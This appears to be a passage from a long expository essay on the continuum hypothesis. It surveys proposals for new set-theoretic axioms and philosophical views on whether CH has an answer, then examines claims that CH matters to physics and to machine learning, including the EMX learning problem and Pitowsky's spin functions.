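Cohen thought the independence proofs settled the matter, because one can adopt CH or its negation and neither choice is the correct one. Gödel thought the proofs only exposed a weakness in the axioms. In a passage quoted in *A Structural Analysis of Infinity in Set Theory and Modern Algebra* (2025), he wrote that undecidability could satisfy people who think the axioms have no well-defined meaning, but "not someone who believes them to describe some well-determined reality."

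Gödel proposed two ways to justify a new axiom. Mathematicians might see that it follows from what they mean by "set", or they might accept it for its consequences, as physicists accept a theory, if it simplified many proofs and solved many problems. His main candidates were large cardinal axioms, which state that extremely large infinite sets exist. In 1947 he predicted that new axioms would eventually disprove CH.

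Large cardinal axioms settled many of the questions about definable sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open, but they did not settle CH. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that this is because forcing can change the truth value of CH with a construction so small, compared with the large cardinals, that it leaves them intact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's programme fails exactly at CH, the

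 test case he chose for it.

Gödel's comparison with physics also has a weakness. Experiments can decide between physical theories that make different predictions. The only consequences of set theory that people can check independently are about computations, and these are the same whether we assume CH or its negation. Supporters of a new axiom must therefore appeal to other consequences, such as a simpler or richer theory of infinite sets, and mathematicians may disagree about which theory is better.

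Chris Freiling tried the other kind of justification in 1986, with an intuition about throwing darts. If CH is true, the real numbers between 0 and 1 have an ordering (not the usual one) in which only countably many numbers come before any given number. Freiling imagined throwing two darts at this interval. The first hits some point x. Only countably many points come before x, and a dart will almost certainly miss any particular countable set, so the second dart should land after x in the ordering. But the order of the throws makes no difference, so the first dart should also land after the second. Both can't happen, so Freiling concluded that CH is false.

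The argument assumes that "the second point comes after the first" has a definite probability. Under CH it has none, because the set of pairs of points where this holds is too irregular to have an area. Similar intuitions about more darts would also rule out ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on as the size of the continuum, and strong enough versions of these intuitions conflict with the axiom of choice.

### Giving up the axiom of choice

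Some mathematicians are willing to accept that conflict. *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* (2026) proposes axioms that contradict the axiom of choice and make Freiling's principle true. The axioms are meant to provide a foundation that stays close to the real numbers and the structures most mathematicians build from them.

Without the axiom of choice, CH splits into separate questions, including whether every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the continuum, and whether the continuum has size ℵ₁. The axiom of determinacy states that in every infinite game of a certain type, in which two players take turns naming natural numbers, one player has a winning strategy. It implies that the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. The continuum does not have size ℵ₁ under this axiom because the real numbers cannot be well-ordered,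 meaning ordered so that every nonempty subset has a least element, as any set of size ℵ₁ can be.

In *The ABCD hypothesis*, Chan (2026) proposes a general pattern for sizes in such a setting. For infinite sizes with α ≤ β and γ ≤ δ, there are no more functions from α to β than from γ to δ exactly when α ≤ γ and β ≤ δ. The pattern fails under the axiom of choice, which implies that there are no more functions from ℵ₀ to ℵ₁ than from ℵ₀ to ℵ₀, although ℵ₁ is larger than ℵ₀. Chan sketches a proof, assuming determinacy, that the pattern holds in a universe built up from the real numbers.

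These proposals do not answer Cantor's question for anyone who accepts choice. Such a person can still treat determinacy as a description of a smaller structure, the one built up from the real numbers, where it is true if enough large cardinals exist.

### Forcing axioms

Many set theorists who think CH is false argue that the universe of sets should be as rich as possible. CH excludes some objects that could exist. For example, under CH there are two sets of real numbers, each with exactly ℵ₁ members in every interval, with no order-preserving pairing between them. Forcing can add such a pairing.

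Forcing axioms formalize this idea. Forcing extends a structure by adding an object that meets every requirement the structure can define. A forcing axiom states that, for a wide class of these constructions and for any ℵ₁ of the requirements, an object that meets them all already exists.

The simplest such axiom refutes CH. Suppose there were only ℵ₁ real numbers. For each real number r, consider the requirement "differs from r". Any finite string of 0s and 1s can be extended to differ from r, so the axiom applies to these ℵ₁ requirements, and some real number meets them all. That number would differ from every real number, including itself, which is impossible.

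A much stronger axiom, Martin's Maximum, implies that the continuum has size exactly ℵ₂. Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah showed in the 1980s that the axiom is consistent if the existence of a certain large cardinal is. Forcing axioms also imply a negative answer to Whitehead's problem about infinite commutative groups, whereas V = L implies a positive one.

The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin had found a rival axiom, (∗), which also makes the size of the continuum ℵ₂. For decades nobody knew whether the two approaches were compatible. In 2021, Asperó and Schindler published a proof that a slightly strengthened form of Martin's Maximum implies (∗). They suggest that one could now argue that mathematicians have found the axioms Gödel expected.

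The agreement is impressive, but weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. Both axioms rely on forcing, and Magidor describes them as having the same intuitive motivation, that the universe of sets is rich. CH arguably expresses a kind of richness too, because it states that a pairing between ℵ₁ and the real numbers exists, and forcing can add one. Woodin also proved in 1985 that if CH is true and enough large cardinals exist, any statement of the form "there is a set of real numbers with property P" is already true if forcing can make it true, as long as one can express P by talking only about real numbers.

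### Woodin's change of mind

Around 2000 Woodin argued that CH is false. If enough large cardinals exist, forcing cannot change the truth value of any statement about a wide class of definable sets of real numbers. Woodin sought an axiom that would give the same stability to statements about sets with at most ℵ₁ members, whose members also have at most ℵ₁ members, and so on. CH can be stated in terms of these sets. Assuming an unproved conjecture, he showed that some axiom provides this stability and that every such axiom makes CH false.

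The result depends on the level chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel argument based on requiring stability for a certain class of statements about sets of real numbers. If another conjecture holds, every axiom that provides this stability implies CH. According to the encyclopedia, the case against CH is somewhat stronger, partly because later work suggests that this other conjecture is false.

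Woodin himself changed direction around 2010, as *Cardinal Characteristics and Computability* (2025) recounts. He began looking for a structure, Ultimate-L, that would be as orderly as Gödel's L but could contain all the large cardinals. An axiom stating that every set belongs to Ultimate-L would make CH true and settle the other questions that forcing leaves open. According to the encyclopedia, other candidates for such an axiom would make CH false, so set theorists would need grounds for choosing among them.

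The plan also depends on conjectures that recent work has put in doubt. One is the HOD Conjecture, which concerns the sets that can be defined using only the ordinals (the "numbers" that measure the lengths of infinite orderings). Roughly, it implies that if certain large cardinals exist, these sets closely resemble the whole universe. In *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture*, Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke (2024) define a new kind of infinity, "exacting" cardinals, and prove that if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible cardinal (another kind of large cardinal), then the HOD Conjecture and Woodin's conjecture about Ultimate-L are both false.

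Joan Bagaria told IFLScience that many people had thought the HOD Conjecture was probably true. Woodin responded in Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025), "I don't buy it at all." They disagree about whether the combination of cardinals is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove. If it is consistent, CH might still be true, but the most developed current programme for establishing CH would lose its basis.

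Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, mentions yet another proposal, which Solovay has defended and which would make the continuum extremely large. The candidates give very different answers:

| Axiom | Size of the continuum |
|---|---|
| V = L | ℵ₁ |
| Every set belongs to Ultimate-L | ℵ₁ |
| Standard large cardinal axioms | not settled |
| Freiling's principle, with choice | at least ℵ₂ |
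| Martin's Maximum | ℵ₂ |
| (∗) | ℵ₂ |
| Solovay's proposal | far larger than ℵ₂ |

### Hamkins's many universes

Joel David Hamkins thinks it is a mistake to wait for the right axiom. He holds that there are many universes of sets, with CH true in some and false in others. Set theorists already know in great detail how to move between these universes, and he regards that knowledge as the answer to the question. He argues that no one will find a "dream solution", a new axiom that everybody recognises as true of sets and that settles CH, because any such axiom would be false in universes that set theorists have studied for decades and found acceptable. He compares proposing one to offering people who have been to Manhattan a principle which implies that only Brooklyn exists.

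A believer in a single universe can reply that set theorists can explore many structures like Cohen's M and M[F] without any of them being an alternative to the full universe. M and M[F] are both countable, so from outside one can see that each lacks nearly all the real numbers. Hamkins answers that forcing can be described over any universe, including the supposedly full one, but the two sides disagree about whether the extended universe then really exists.

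The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty for some views of this kind. Suppose the legitimate universes are all those reachable from a given one by forcing, and a statement counts as true only if it is true in all of them. Woodin proved that, if another of his conjectures holds, a large class of truths about the whole universe could then be computed from the truths about one small part of it. This conflicts with the common idea that the universe of sets is too rich for any part to reflect it so fully.

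Hamkins also offers a thought experiment to show that mathematicians could easily have accepted CH. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, and critics complained that nobody could say what these numbers were. Hamkins imagines that Newton and Leibniz had been a little clearer and had described a second number system, the hyperreals, which obeys the same laws as the real numbers and in which infinitesimals fill every gap. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that calculus can be built on such numbers.

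In the imagined history, the hyperreals become as familiar as the real numbers, and around 1900 mathematicians look for axioms that determine them up to isomorphism. ZFC is not enough to do this. CH is equivalent to the claim that there is only one smallest number system, up to isomorphism, that obeys the elementary algebraic laws of the real numbers and fills every gap describable by two countable sequences. If CH is false, there are several non-isomorphic ones. The imagined mathematicians therefore adopt CH as an axiom necessary for calculus. When they later discover forcing, they regard universes where CH fails as curiosities.

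Hamkins considers a serious objection to this story. Jean Esterle's work shows that ZFC alone singles out one of these number systems, the one that fits inside all the others, so the imagined mathematicians could have chosen it without needing CH. Hamkins replies that other systems would be equally natural choices for "the" hyperreals, and that only CH makes these candidates coincide. He thinks the story supports pluralism, because reasonable people could have adopted different axioms, but he concedes that someone who believes in a single universe could treat it as an argument that CH is true. Hamkins (2026) was still presenting the idea at a September seminar at the University of Notre Dame.

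### Feferman and Maddy

Solomon Feferman, who denied that incompleteness limits physics, argued in 2011 that CH is not a definite mathematical question. He had no such doubts about arithmetic. Counting generates the natural numbers one after another, which he thought gives us a clear idea of all of them, but nothing similar generates the sets of natural numbers. CH is about *arbitrary* sets, whether or not anyone can define them, and Feferman considered the idea of an arbitrary set inherently vague. Allowing only constructible sets would make it precise, but the question would then no longer be about arbitrary sets.

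He proposed to express this in a logical system where "A or not A" holds automatically for statements about numbers, but not for statements about all sets of real numbers. He conjectured that the system could not prove "CH or not CH", and Michael Rathjen later proved the conjecture.

Rathjen's theorem makes Feferman's position precise but gives no reason to adopt it, since Feferman designed the system to treat arbitrary sets as indefinite. His opponents point out that mathematicians reason about all sets of natural numbers every day without trouble, and that large cardinals have given a coherent picture of many of these sets. A more sceptical critic can object that Feferman took "finite" to be clear, although Field and Hamkins raise similar doubts about that concept.

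Penelope Maddy thinks that axioms should be judged by the methods and aims of set theory itself, not on general philosophical grounds. She calls this view naturalism. Set theorists want a theory that can represent all of mathematics without restricting it needlessly. This gives them good reason to reject V = L, whatever one thinks about the nature of sets, and may one day give them good reason to adopt an axiom that settles CH. In a 1988 article that Hamkins quotes, she called it "an historical accident" that the present axioms are standard.

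Maddy's approach fits the way set theorists argue about forcing axioms and Ultimate-L. But it offers little help if two incompatible theories serve the aims of set theory equally well. Even if one theory clearly served them better, that would show only which axiom is best to adopt. Gödel wanted to know whether CH is true, and he would have asked why the most useful axiom should also be true.

### Kreisel's point

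The logician Georg Kreisel argued in the 1960s that CH has an answer, and that the independence proofs depend on using first-order logic. The axioms of second-order ZFC apply to all collections of sets, much as Dedekind's axioms apply to all collections of numbers. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1930 that any two structures that satisfy these axioms match, except that one may continue to higher stages than the other.

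CH concerns sets of real numbers, which appear at a very low stage, so it is either true in all of these structures or false in all of them. Either CH or its negation therefore follows from the second-order axioms. Kreisel contrasted this with the parallel postulate, which remains independent even when the other axioms of geometry are second-order.

Nobody knows whether CH or its negation follows from second-order ZFC, because no formal system can derive everything that follows from second-order axioms. Second-order ZFC settles CH only if "all collections" has a definite range, an assumption that Dedekind's axioms also need and that Feferman and Hamkins reject. The theorem that second-order ZFC settles CH is true in both M and M[F], but if CH is true in M, then the consequence is CH in M and its negation in M[F].

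Kreisel's argument is still useful against the common mistake of concluding that CH lacks a truth value just because it is independent of ZFC. The independence of G from PA does not imply that G lacks a truth value either. A structuralist who thinks that second-order axioms describe a definite structure can hold that CH is true or that it is false.

### What each reading must assume

On the barrier reading, CH is a fact that nobody can know. Kiefer takes this view when he concludes that physicists who describe space-time as a continuum face a permanent "ignorabimus". The barrier reading requires two assumptions that the theorems of Gödel and Cohen do not establish. The first is that there is one definite totality of sets of real numbers, so that CH is either true or false. The second is that CH is absolutely undecidable, so that no justified axiom could ever settle it. Gödel accepted the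 first but rejected the second.

It is hard to find evidence for the second assumption that does not weaken the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that mathematicians might come to regard CH as absolutely undecidable if the programmes for finding new axioms kept giving conflicting answers, but adds that this would also strengthen the case for pluralism. If equally good theories of sets disagreed about CH for ever, one explanation would be that CH has a truth value people cannot discover. A simpler one would be that the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers was never definite enough to determine an answer.

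The pluralist form of the structuralist reading, which denies that there is a hidden fact about CH, treats CH like the question whether multiplication in a group is commutative, whose answer depends on the group. This reading must assume that no structure is the intended one. Cohen's proof does not establish this, because its structures leave out real numbers that a believer in the full universe would include. But the assumption is easier to defend for sets than for numbers. A structure in which a machine halts after a non-standard number of steps misdescribes the machine, which actually runs for ever. M and M[F] can both have exactly the ordinary numbers and agree about whether each machine halts. Someone can therefore accept Feferman's view that CH has no definite answer while holding that every program either halts or runs for ever.

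## The continuum hypothesis in the sciences

Scientists use real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis (CH) is a claim about how many there are. Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, found it unclear how physicists could test such a claim. CH could matter indirectly if deriving a prediction required it or its negation, but a theorem rules this out for any prediction that a computer can calculate.

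### Why calculations cannot depend on CH

Neither CH nor its negation helps to prove an arithmetical sentence that ZFC cannot prove alone, because L and the structures built by forcing have the same natural numbers as the structures they come from. If someone proves an arithmetical sentence A from ZFC together with CH, there is even a mechanical way to remove CH from the proof:

1. Wherever the proof speaks of sets, read "constructible sets", meaning the members of Gödel's structure L.
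2. Read this way, CH and all the axioms of ZFC become theorems of ZFC. Gödel proved this in 1938.
3. The rules of inference work as before. So the reworded proof, with the proofs of those theorems filled in, is a proof in ZFC.
4. Its conclusion is A, restricted to constructible objects. But every natural number is constructible, so the restriction makes no difference.

Numerical predictions are simple arithmetical sentences. With gravity at 9.81 metres per second squared, Newton's laws give a one-metre pendulum a period of 2.006 seconds for small swings. If a program calculates this period, "This program prints 2.006" is a sentence about a finite computation, and even Q can prove it. The argument about CH is more useful for general claims, such as the claim that a method of calculation always gives an answer. If ZFC with CH proves such a claim about a program, ZFC can prove it without CH.

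ZFC may still fail to settle an arithmetical sentence that matters to a scientist, but adding CH or its negation as an axiom would not settle it. Forcing cannot show that ZFC leaves such a sentence undecided, because forcing does not change which arithmetical sentences are true. In *Logical Dreams*, Saharon Shelah lists as a "dream" a method comparable to forcing that would show that ZFC does not decide "reasonable" arithmetical statements. *Dependent Choice, Properness, and Generic Absoluteness* (2018) contrasts CH with the familiar independent sentences of arithmetic, which are either about formal systems or designed to show that some system is incomplete.

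### Statements about real numbers

Some physical claims are not arithmetical because they refer to all real numbers or all continuous functions. An example is the claim that some starting position keeps a satellite in orbit whatever smooth force disturbs it. A single real number can encode a continuous function, because the function's values at fractions determine all its other values. The claim therefore has the form "there is a real number x such that, for all real numbers y, x and y are related in a certain way", where the definition of the relation quantifies only over natural numbers.

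Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1961 that statements of this form have the same truth value in a structure for ZFC and in its version of L. Forcing also preserves their truth value, a result that *Terminal Absoluteness of Collapse Forcings* (2025) calls the most fundamental of its kind. So the argument for arithmetical sentences applies to them too, and neither CH nor its negation can settle one that ZFC leaves open.

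Forcing can make CH true without adding any real numbers, so it leaves every statement about natural and real numbers unchanged, however complicated. If ZFC with CH proves such a statement, ZFC alone proves it. The negation of CH does have new consequences of this kind. L contains at most ℵ₁ real numbers, so if CH is false, some real number is not constructible. ZFC alone cannot prove that such a number exists, but nobody has connected its existence with a measurement.

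CH can therefore help prove a new statement only if it involves arbitrary sets or functions of real numbers, including those that no formula defines.

### Feferman's weak system

Feferman asked how much mathematics scientists need. In his letter to The New York Review of Books about Dyson, he referred readers to his 1998 book *In the Light of Logic*, which discusses a system he called W after Hermann Weyl. In 1918, Weyl rebuilt much of calculus without assuming that all sets of natural numbers form a finished collection. W can describe real numbers and functions of them, but it has no axiom that collects all the subsets of an infinite set. Feferman and Gerhard Jäger proved that PA proves every arithmetical sentence that W proves.

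In ordinary calculus, every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound, the smallest number that no member exceeds. In W, this principle applies only to sequences, but that is usually enough. For example, to find the highest temperature along a metal rod, one can take the least upper bound of the temperatures at positions given by fractions. These temperatures form a sequence, and since temperature varies continuously, no other point on the rod is hotter than their least upper bound. Feferman used similar methods to reconstruct the theory of integration and much of the mathematics of quantum mechanics. ZFC can reproduce the proofs in W, so their conclusions hold whether or not CH is true.

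The claim that all the mathematics scientists use fits into W is a conjecture based on many examples, and a new theory could be an exception. Feferman himself mentioned two possible exceptions: the use of unusually large infinite-dimensional spaces in quantum field theory, and Itamar Pitowsky's model of spin.

Philosophers who follow W. V. Quine object for a different reason. They hold that the success of science is evidence for the mathematics scientists use, which is ordinary mathematics, not W. If W gives the same predictions, Feferman could answer that their success is no evidence for the additional sets that ordinary mathematics assumes.

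Clarke-Doane (2025), in *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, argues that physics depends on set theory more than such surveys suggest. Physicists often claim that *almost all* starting states lead to a certain result. Such a claim makes sense only if the set of those states is measurable, meaning it has a definite size, such as an area or a probability. Whether a set is measurable can depend on the axioms of set theory, even when a formula defines the set.

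One of Clarke-Doane's examples is a square plate that loses heat only at the points of a certain set, which he defines by a formula. If V = L, this set has no well-defined area, and the standard form of the heat equation for the plate contains an integral that does not exist. If enough large cardinals exist, the same formula defines a set with a well-defined area, and the equation makes sense. He does not suggest that anyone could make such a plate. He also proves a similar result for a model of magnetism on an infinite lattice, but he grants that finite systems avoid the problem. It is an open question whether this problem affects the probabilities physicists actually use.

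These examples depend on the choice between V = L and large cardinals, not on CH. Starting from a universe with enough large cardinals, one can force CH to hold without adding real numbers, and all the sets in his examples remain measurable.

### A learning problem

One question in machine learning theory does depend on the size of the continuum. In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) studied a task that they later called "estimating the maximum", or EMX. The version published in 2019 illustrates it with a website owner who wants to show the advertisement that appeals to the most visitors. Each advertisement appeals to a set of people. The owner sees a sample of visitors and must choose one of these sets without knowing how likely each person is to visit.

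In the case that depends on the continuum, the "visitors" are real numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees a sample from an unknown probability distribution concentrated on finitely many of these numbers, and may then choose any finite set of numbers between 0 and 1. It succeeds if its set has a probability of more than 2/3. The question is whether some rule, with some fixed sample size, succeeds at least two times in three for every such distribution. This is difficult because the distribution may be spread over a billion numbers, and the learner sees only a few of them.

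The task is easy if the points are natural numbers. The learner draws eight and names every number up to the largest. A ninth draw would have at most a 1/9 chance of exceeding the other eight. So the learner's set misses at most 1/9 of the probability on average, and it can miss 1/3 or more at most one time in three. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) compares this with how the Allies could estimate German tank production in the Second World War from the highest serial number on a captured tank.

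The same rule fails for real numbers in their usual order, because infinitely many lie below any number greater than 0. But if CH is true, the real numbers have another ordering, the one in Freiling's argument about darts, where only countably many come before any given number. For each number x, one can then choose a list of all the numbers that come before it. The learner proceeds as follows:

1. Find the sample point x that comes last in the ordering. Every other sample point is on x's list.
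2. Find the sample point y that is furthest along that list.
3. Name x and everything on its list as far as y.

Suppose that someone draws 18 points and hides one from the learner. The learner's set still contains the hidden point unless that point was the x or the y of all 18. So on average, a learner with 17 points misses at most 2/18, or 1/9, of the probability, as with the natural numbers.

If the continuum has size ℵ₂, the learner needs another ordering and must pick three points instead of two. Each larger size adds another point.

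| Size of the set of possible points | Points the learner picks out | Sample that is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| ℵ₀ | 1 | 8 |
| ℵ₁ | 2 | 17 |
| ℵ₂ | 3 | 26 |
| ℵ₃ | 4 | 35 |
| larger than ℵₙ for every finite n | no fixed number is enough | none |

To prove the result in the last row, Ben-David and colleagues showed that any successful learner provides a way to summarise any k + 1 points, for some number k, using only k of them. A fixed rule uses those k points to construct a finite set that contains the omitted point.

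Suppose this works for a set X, and let Y be an infinite subset of X with smaller cardinality. Applying the rule to every group of k points in Y yields no more points in total than Y has, so some point x in X never appears. If we add x to any k points of Y, the dropped point cannot be x, because the rule never reconstructs x from points of Y alone. The dropped point is therefore one of the k points from Y, and the rule can reconstruct it from x and the other k − 1. Since x is the same every time, k − 1 points are enough to summarise k points of Y.

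Each move to a smaller infinite size therefore reduces the number of points needed by one. If X is larger than every ℵₙ, there are enough smaller infinite sizes to repeat this until no points are needed. One fixed finite set would then have to contain every point of an infinite set, which is impossible.

The task is therefore solvable exactly if the size of the continuum is ℵₙ for some finite n. ZFC does not settle this, since it allows the continuum to be ℵ₁ or larger than every ℵₙ. In the *Nature* commentary *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, Reyzin states that the task is solvable if and only if CH is true. This is too strong, because under Martin's Maximum the continuum is ℵ₂, so CH is false but the task is solvable. He also writes that the answer is "forever beyond reach", which assumes that no justified new axiom could settle the size of the continuum.

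### Functions and algorithms

Ben-David and colleagues compared two models of ZFC with the same natural and real numbers. CH is true in one, and in the other the continuum is larger than every ℵₙ. Both models contain the same samples and the same finite sets, but only the one where CH is true contains a function that turns samples into successful answers.

That function depends on an ordering and on infinitely many lists, which the axiom of choice guarantees exist but does not describe. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that the problem may not arise in practice. They traced the independence to a definition of learning that requires a suitable function to exist but does not require an algorithm. Taylor argues that no algorithm could use such an ordering.

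Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proved that the task has no solution if the function must be Borel measurable, a very wide class that includes every function an algorithm could compute. His argument is easiest to follow for a continuous rule, one that never jumps, that reduces three points to two. Such a rule cannot switch from dropping the smallest point to dropping another, so suppose that it always drops the smallest. It then reduces 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to the pair 0.5 and 0.9, as it does 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and infinitely many other triples. No finite set can contain all the points it dropped. Hart extended this to Borel measurable rules and suggested that the original paper's title should have been "EMX-learning is impossible".

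Hart also pointed out that the original problem doesn't require real numbers, since fractions could label the visitors just as well. The fractions are countable, so one can list them, and the learner can output every fraction up to the sample point furthest along the list. Eight sample points are then enough, whether or not CH is true. Hart left open whether this learner would be useful.

Requiring an algorithm and a countable set of points does not remove every kind of independence. Taylor suggests building a Turing machine like Yedidia and Aaronson's into an otherwise ordinary learning problem, so that success depends on whether the machine halts. But this independence comes from arithmetic, and CH has no effect on it.

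Other work in learning theory rules out arbitrary functions. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) uses CH to construct an example where even a very simple strategy has no definite probability of success, and concludes that learning problems with random data need measurability conditions. *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) includes Borel measurability in its definition of a learner.

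In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) deliberately allow arbitrary functions again. Their learner must identify an unknown set from examples of its members alone. Each candidate set is either a single point or the same infinite set A plus one extra point, which differs from candidate to candidate. If the sample contains several different points of A and nothing else, the learner has to guess the extra point. A learner that can toss coins spreads its guesses over many candidates, so it rarely makes any particular mistake, and ZFC proves that this works.

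Without coins, the learner has to get this variety from the sample. Whether it can do so depends on the axioms when A has size ℵ_ω, the first size larger than every ℵₙ. A suitable function exists if the continuum is larger than A, but not if the generalised continuum hypothesis is true. That hypothesis states that no set is larger than an infinite set but smaller than the collection of that set's subsets. A very large continuum thus makes this task solvable but EMX unsolvable. The difference doesn't affect programming in practice, since ZFC settles which of these problems a learner can solve without coins when the set of points is countable.

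### Pitowsky's spin functions

Pitowsky's possible exception to Feferman's conjecture concerns electrons. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, "up" or "down". If the first result is "up", quantum mechanics predicts that a second measurement, at an angle θ to the first, will also give "up" with probability cos²(θ/2), which is 75 per cent at 60 degrees. Some physicists hoped to explain these probabilities by hidden variables, values that the electron has for every direction before anyone measures it. In 1964 John Bell proved that hidden variables of a natural kind cannot reproduce the predictions for certain pairs of electrons if measuring one electron does not affect the other.

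In 1982 Pitowsky used CH to construct a function that assigns "up" or "down" to every direction in space, with opposite values for opposite directions. For any direction with the value "up", the directions at 60 degrees to it form a circle, and exactly 75 per cent of that circle has the value "up". The function also gives the right proportion for every other direction and angle.

CH makes such a construction possible because it lets one order the circles so that only countably many come before any given one. One then assigns values to the points of each circle in this order. Two circles meet in at most two points, so the earlier steps have fixed the values at only countably many points of each new circle, too few to affect its proportions. One can choose the remaining values to give the required percentage. The resulting function has definite proportions on each circle but is not measurable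 on the sphere, so the usual proofs of Bell's theorem, which average over all the hidden values, do not apply directly.

Farah and Magidor (2012), in *Independence of the existence of Pitowsky spin models*, proved that ZFC alone cannot show that Pitowsky's spin functions exist. They used forcing to build a model of ZFC in which any such function would be measurable, and Bell's argument rules out measurable ones. CH is enough to construct the functions, but so is a weaker principle, Martin's axiom.

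Even if the functions exist, they do not give a successful theory of electrons. Farah and Magidor cite an argument by the physicist David Mermin that applies whether or not the functions are measurable. Arguments of this type consider many pairs of electrons. For each pair, let a and a′ be the values of one electron along two directions, and b and b′ the values of the other along two more, writing 1 for "up" and −1 for "down". Then

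ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

One of the brackets on the right is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is always 2 or −2. Its average over any finite number of pairs therefore lies between −2 and 2. For suitable directions, quantum mechanics predicts an average of size 2√2, about 2.83, and experimental results agree with this prediction. Experimenters can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but if they choose which one at random, their averages should be close to those for all the pairs. The calculation uses only finite lists of 1s and −1s, so it doesn't depend on whether CH is true.

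Farah and Magidor say they have no physically meaningful statement whose truth depends on the axioms of set theory. They still think their result gives some support to the idea that scientists might one day choose between set theories based on their consequences for science. Pitowsky's functions cannot be used to make that choice, because they disagree with experiment even in universes of set theory where they exist.

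### Kiefer on the space-time continuum

Kiefer argues that CH matters to physics because present theories treat space-time as a continuum, with as many points as there are real numbers. He concludes that anyone seeking a final theory of this kind has to address CH. He told Wolchover that CH may make such a theory incomplete, and that a final theory should therefore not involve a continuum.

A theory can use real numbers without depending on how many there are. Einstein's equations relate the curvature of space-time at each point to the matter there, and they are the same whether the continuum has size ℵ₁ or ℵ₂. Tarski's theory of the real numbers describes a continuum and is complete. CH does not count against its completeness because the theory cannot express CH. The theory of the whole numbers, which are discrete, is incomplete once it includes both addition and multiplication. Replacing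 a continuum with separate points therefore does not guarantee a complete theory.

Kiefer's essay also gives the size of the real numbers as ℵ₁. That is CH itself, which he goes on to describe as undecidable.

Kiefer's main example in the interview is the spectral gap. He says that CH makes it undecidable whether certain atomic systems have an energy gap, because the calculation assumes that the atoms inhabit a space-time continuum. But Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf placed their particles on a lattice with countably many sites and derived undecidability from the halting problem, as Kiefer's own essay correctly states. CH could not be the cause in any case, because each of their lattices is gapless exactly if a certain program never halts, and neither CH nor its negation settles any halting question that ZFC leaves open.

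The essay also applies the spectral gap theorem to the question of why quarks never appear on their own and to the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, a proposed equation for quantum gravity. The theorem shows that no algorithm works for every member of an infinite family of lattices. This does not put the answer for any one physical theory out of reach, so Kiefer would need a separate argument for each problem.

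He also cites Robert Geroch and James Hartle, who studied calculations in quantum gravity that add up contributions from all possible four-dimensional shapes of space-time. No algorithm can tell in every case whether two such shapes are the same apart from stretching and bending. Although these shapes are continuous, the problem already arises for those that can be described completely by a finite list of blocks and instructions for gluing them together, and there are only countably many such lists.

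In the interview, Kiefer attributes other difficulties to the uncountable number of points, including the infinite energies in quantum field theory. Those infinities arise largely because the theory allows fields to vary over arbitrarily short distances. Even a countable space, such as one whose points have only fractions as coordinates, would contain arbitrarily short distances. A smallest length might remove these infinities, but this would have nothing to do with CH.

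### What a finite world would change

Discrete space and time, with a countable infinity of points, would not be enough to rule out undecidability, although Kiefer told Wolchover that physicists can avoid it only under that condition. In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can determine, for every finite set of Wang tiles, whether copies of them can cover an infinite plane with matching edges. This problem is discrete, since the tiles divide the plane into separate squares and each square has only finitely many possible tiles. Conway's Game of Life is discrete in both space and time, and questions about its long-run behaviour are also undecidable.

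CH has no bearing on these questions either. A set of tiles can cover the plane if and only if it can fill a square of every finite size. A computer can check each size by trying every arrangement, so "These tiles cover the plane" is a universal arithmetical sentence.

Kiefer makes the stronger demand that the world be finite as well as discrete, which would remove the undecidability. Suppose a world has N possible states and its laws determine each state from the one before. Within N steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. One can therefore find out whether something will ever happen by following the world until it repeats. Kiefer cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the observable universe can register about 10¹²⁰ bits. That would allow 2 to the power 10¹²⁰ states, far too many for any computer inside the universe to go through, but an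 algorithm would exist in principle.

Questions about an infinite world can still be decidable. Every sentence of elementary geometry can be proved or disproved in Tarski's theory, even though the plane it describes is infinite. Even in a finite world, physicists could not decide whether a theory is final, which is the question in Kiefer's essay, because a later experiment could still contradict the theory. Kiefer accepts that only observation can show whether space is continuous or discrete.
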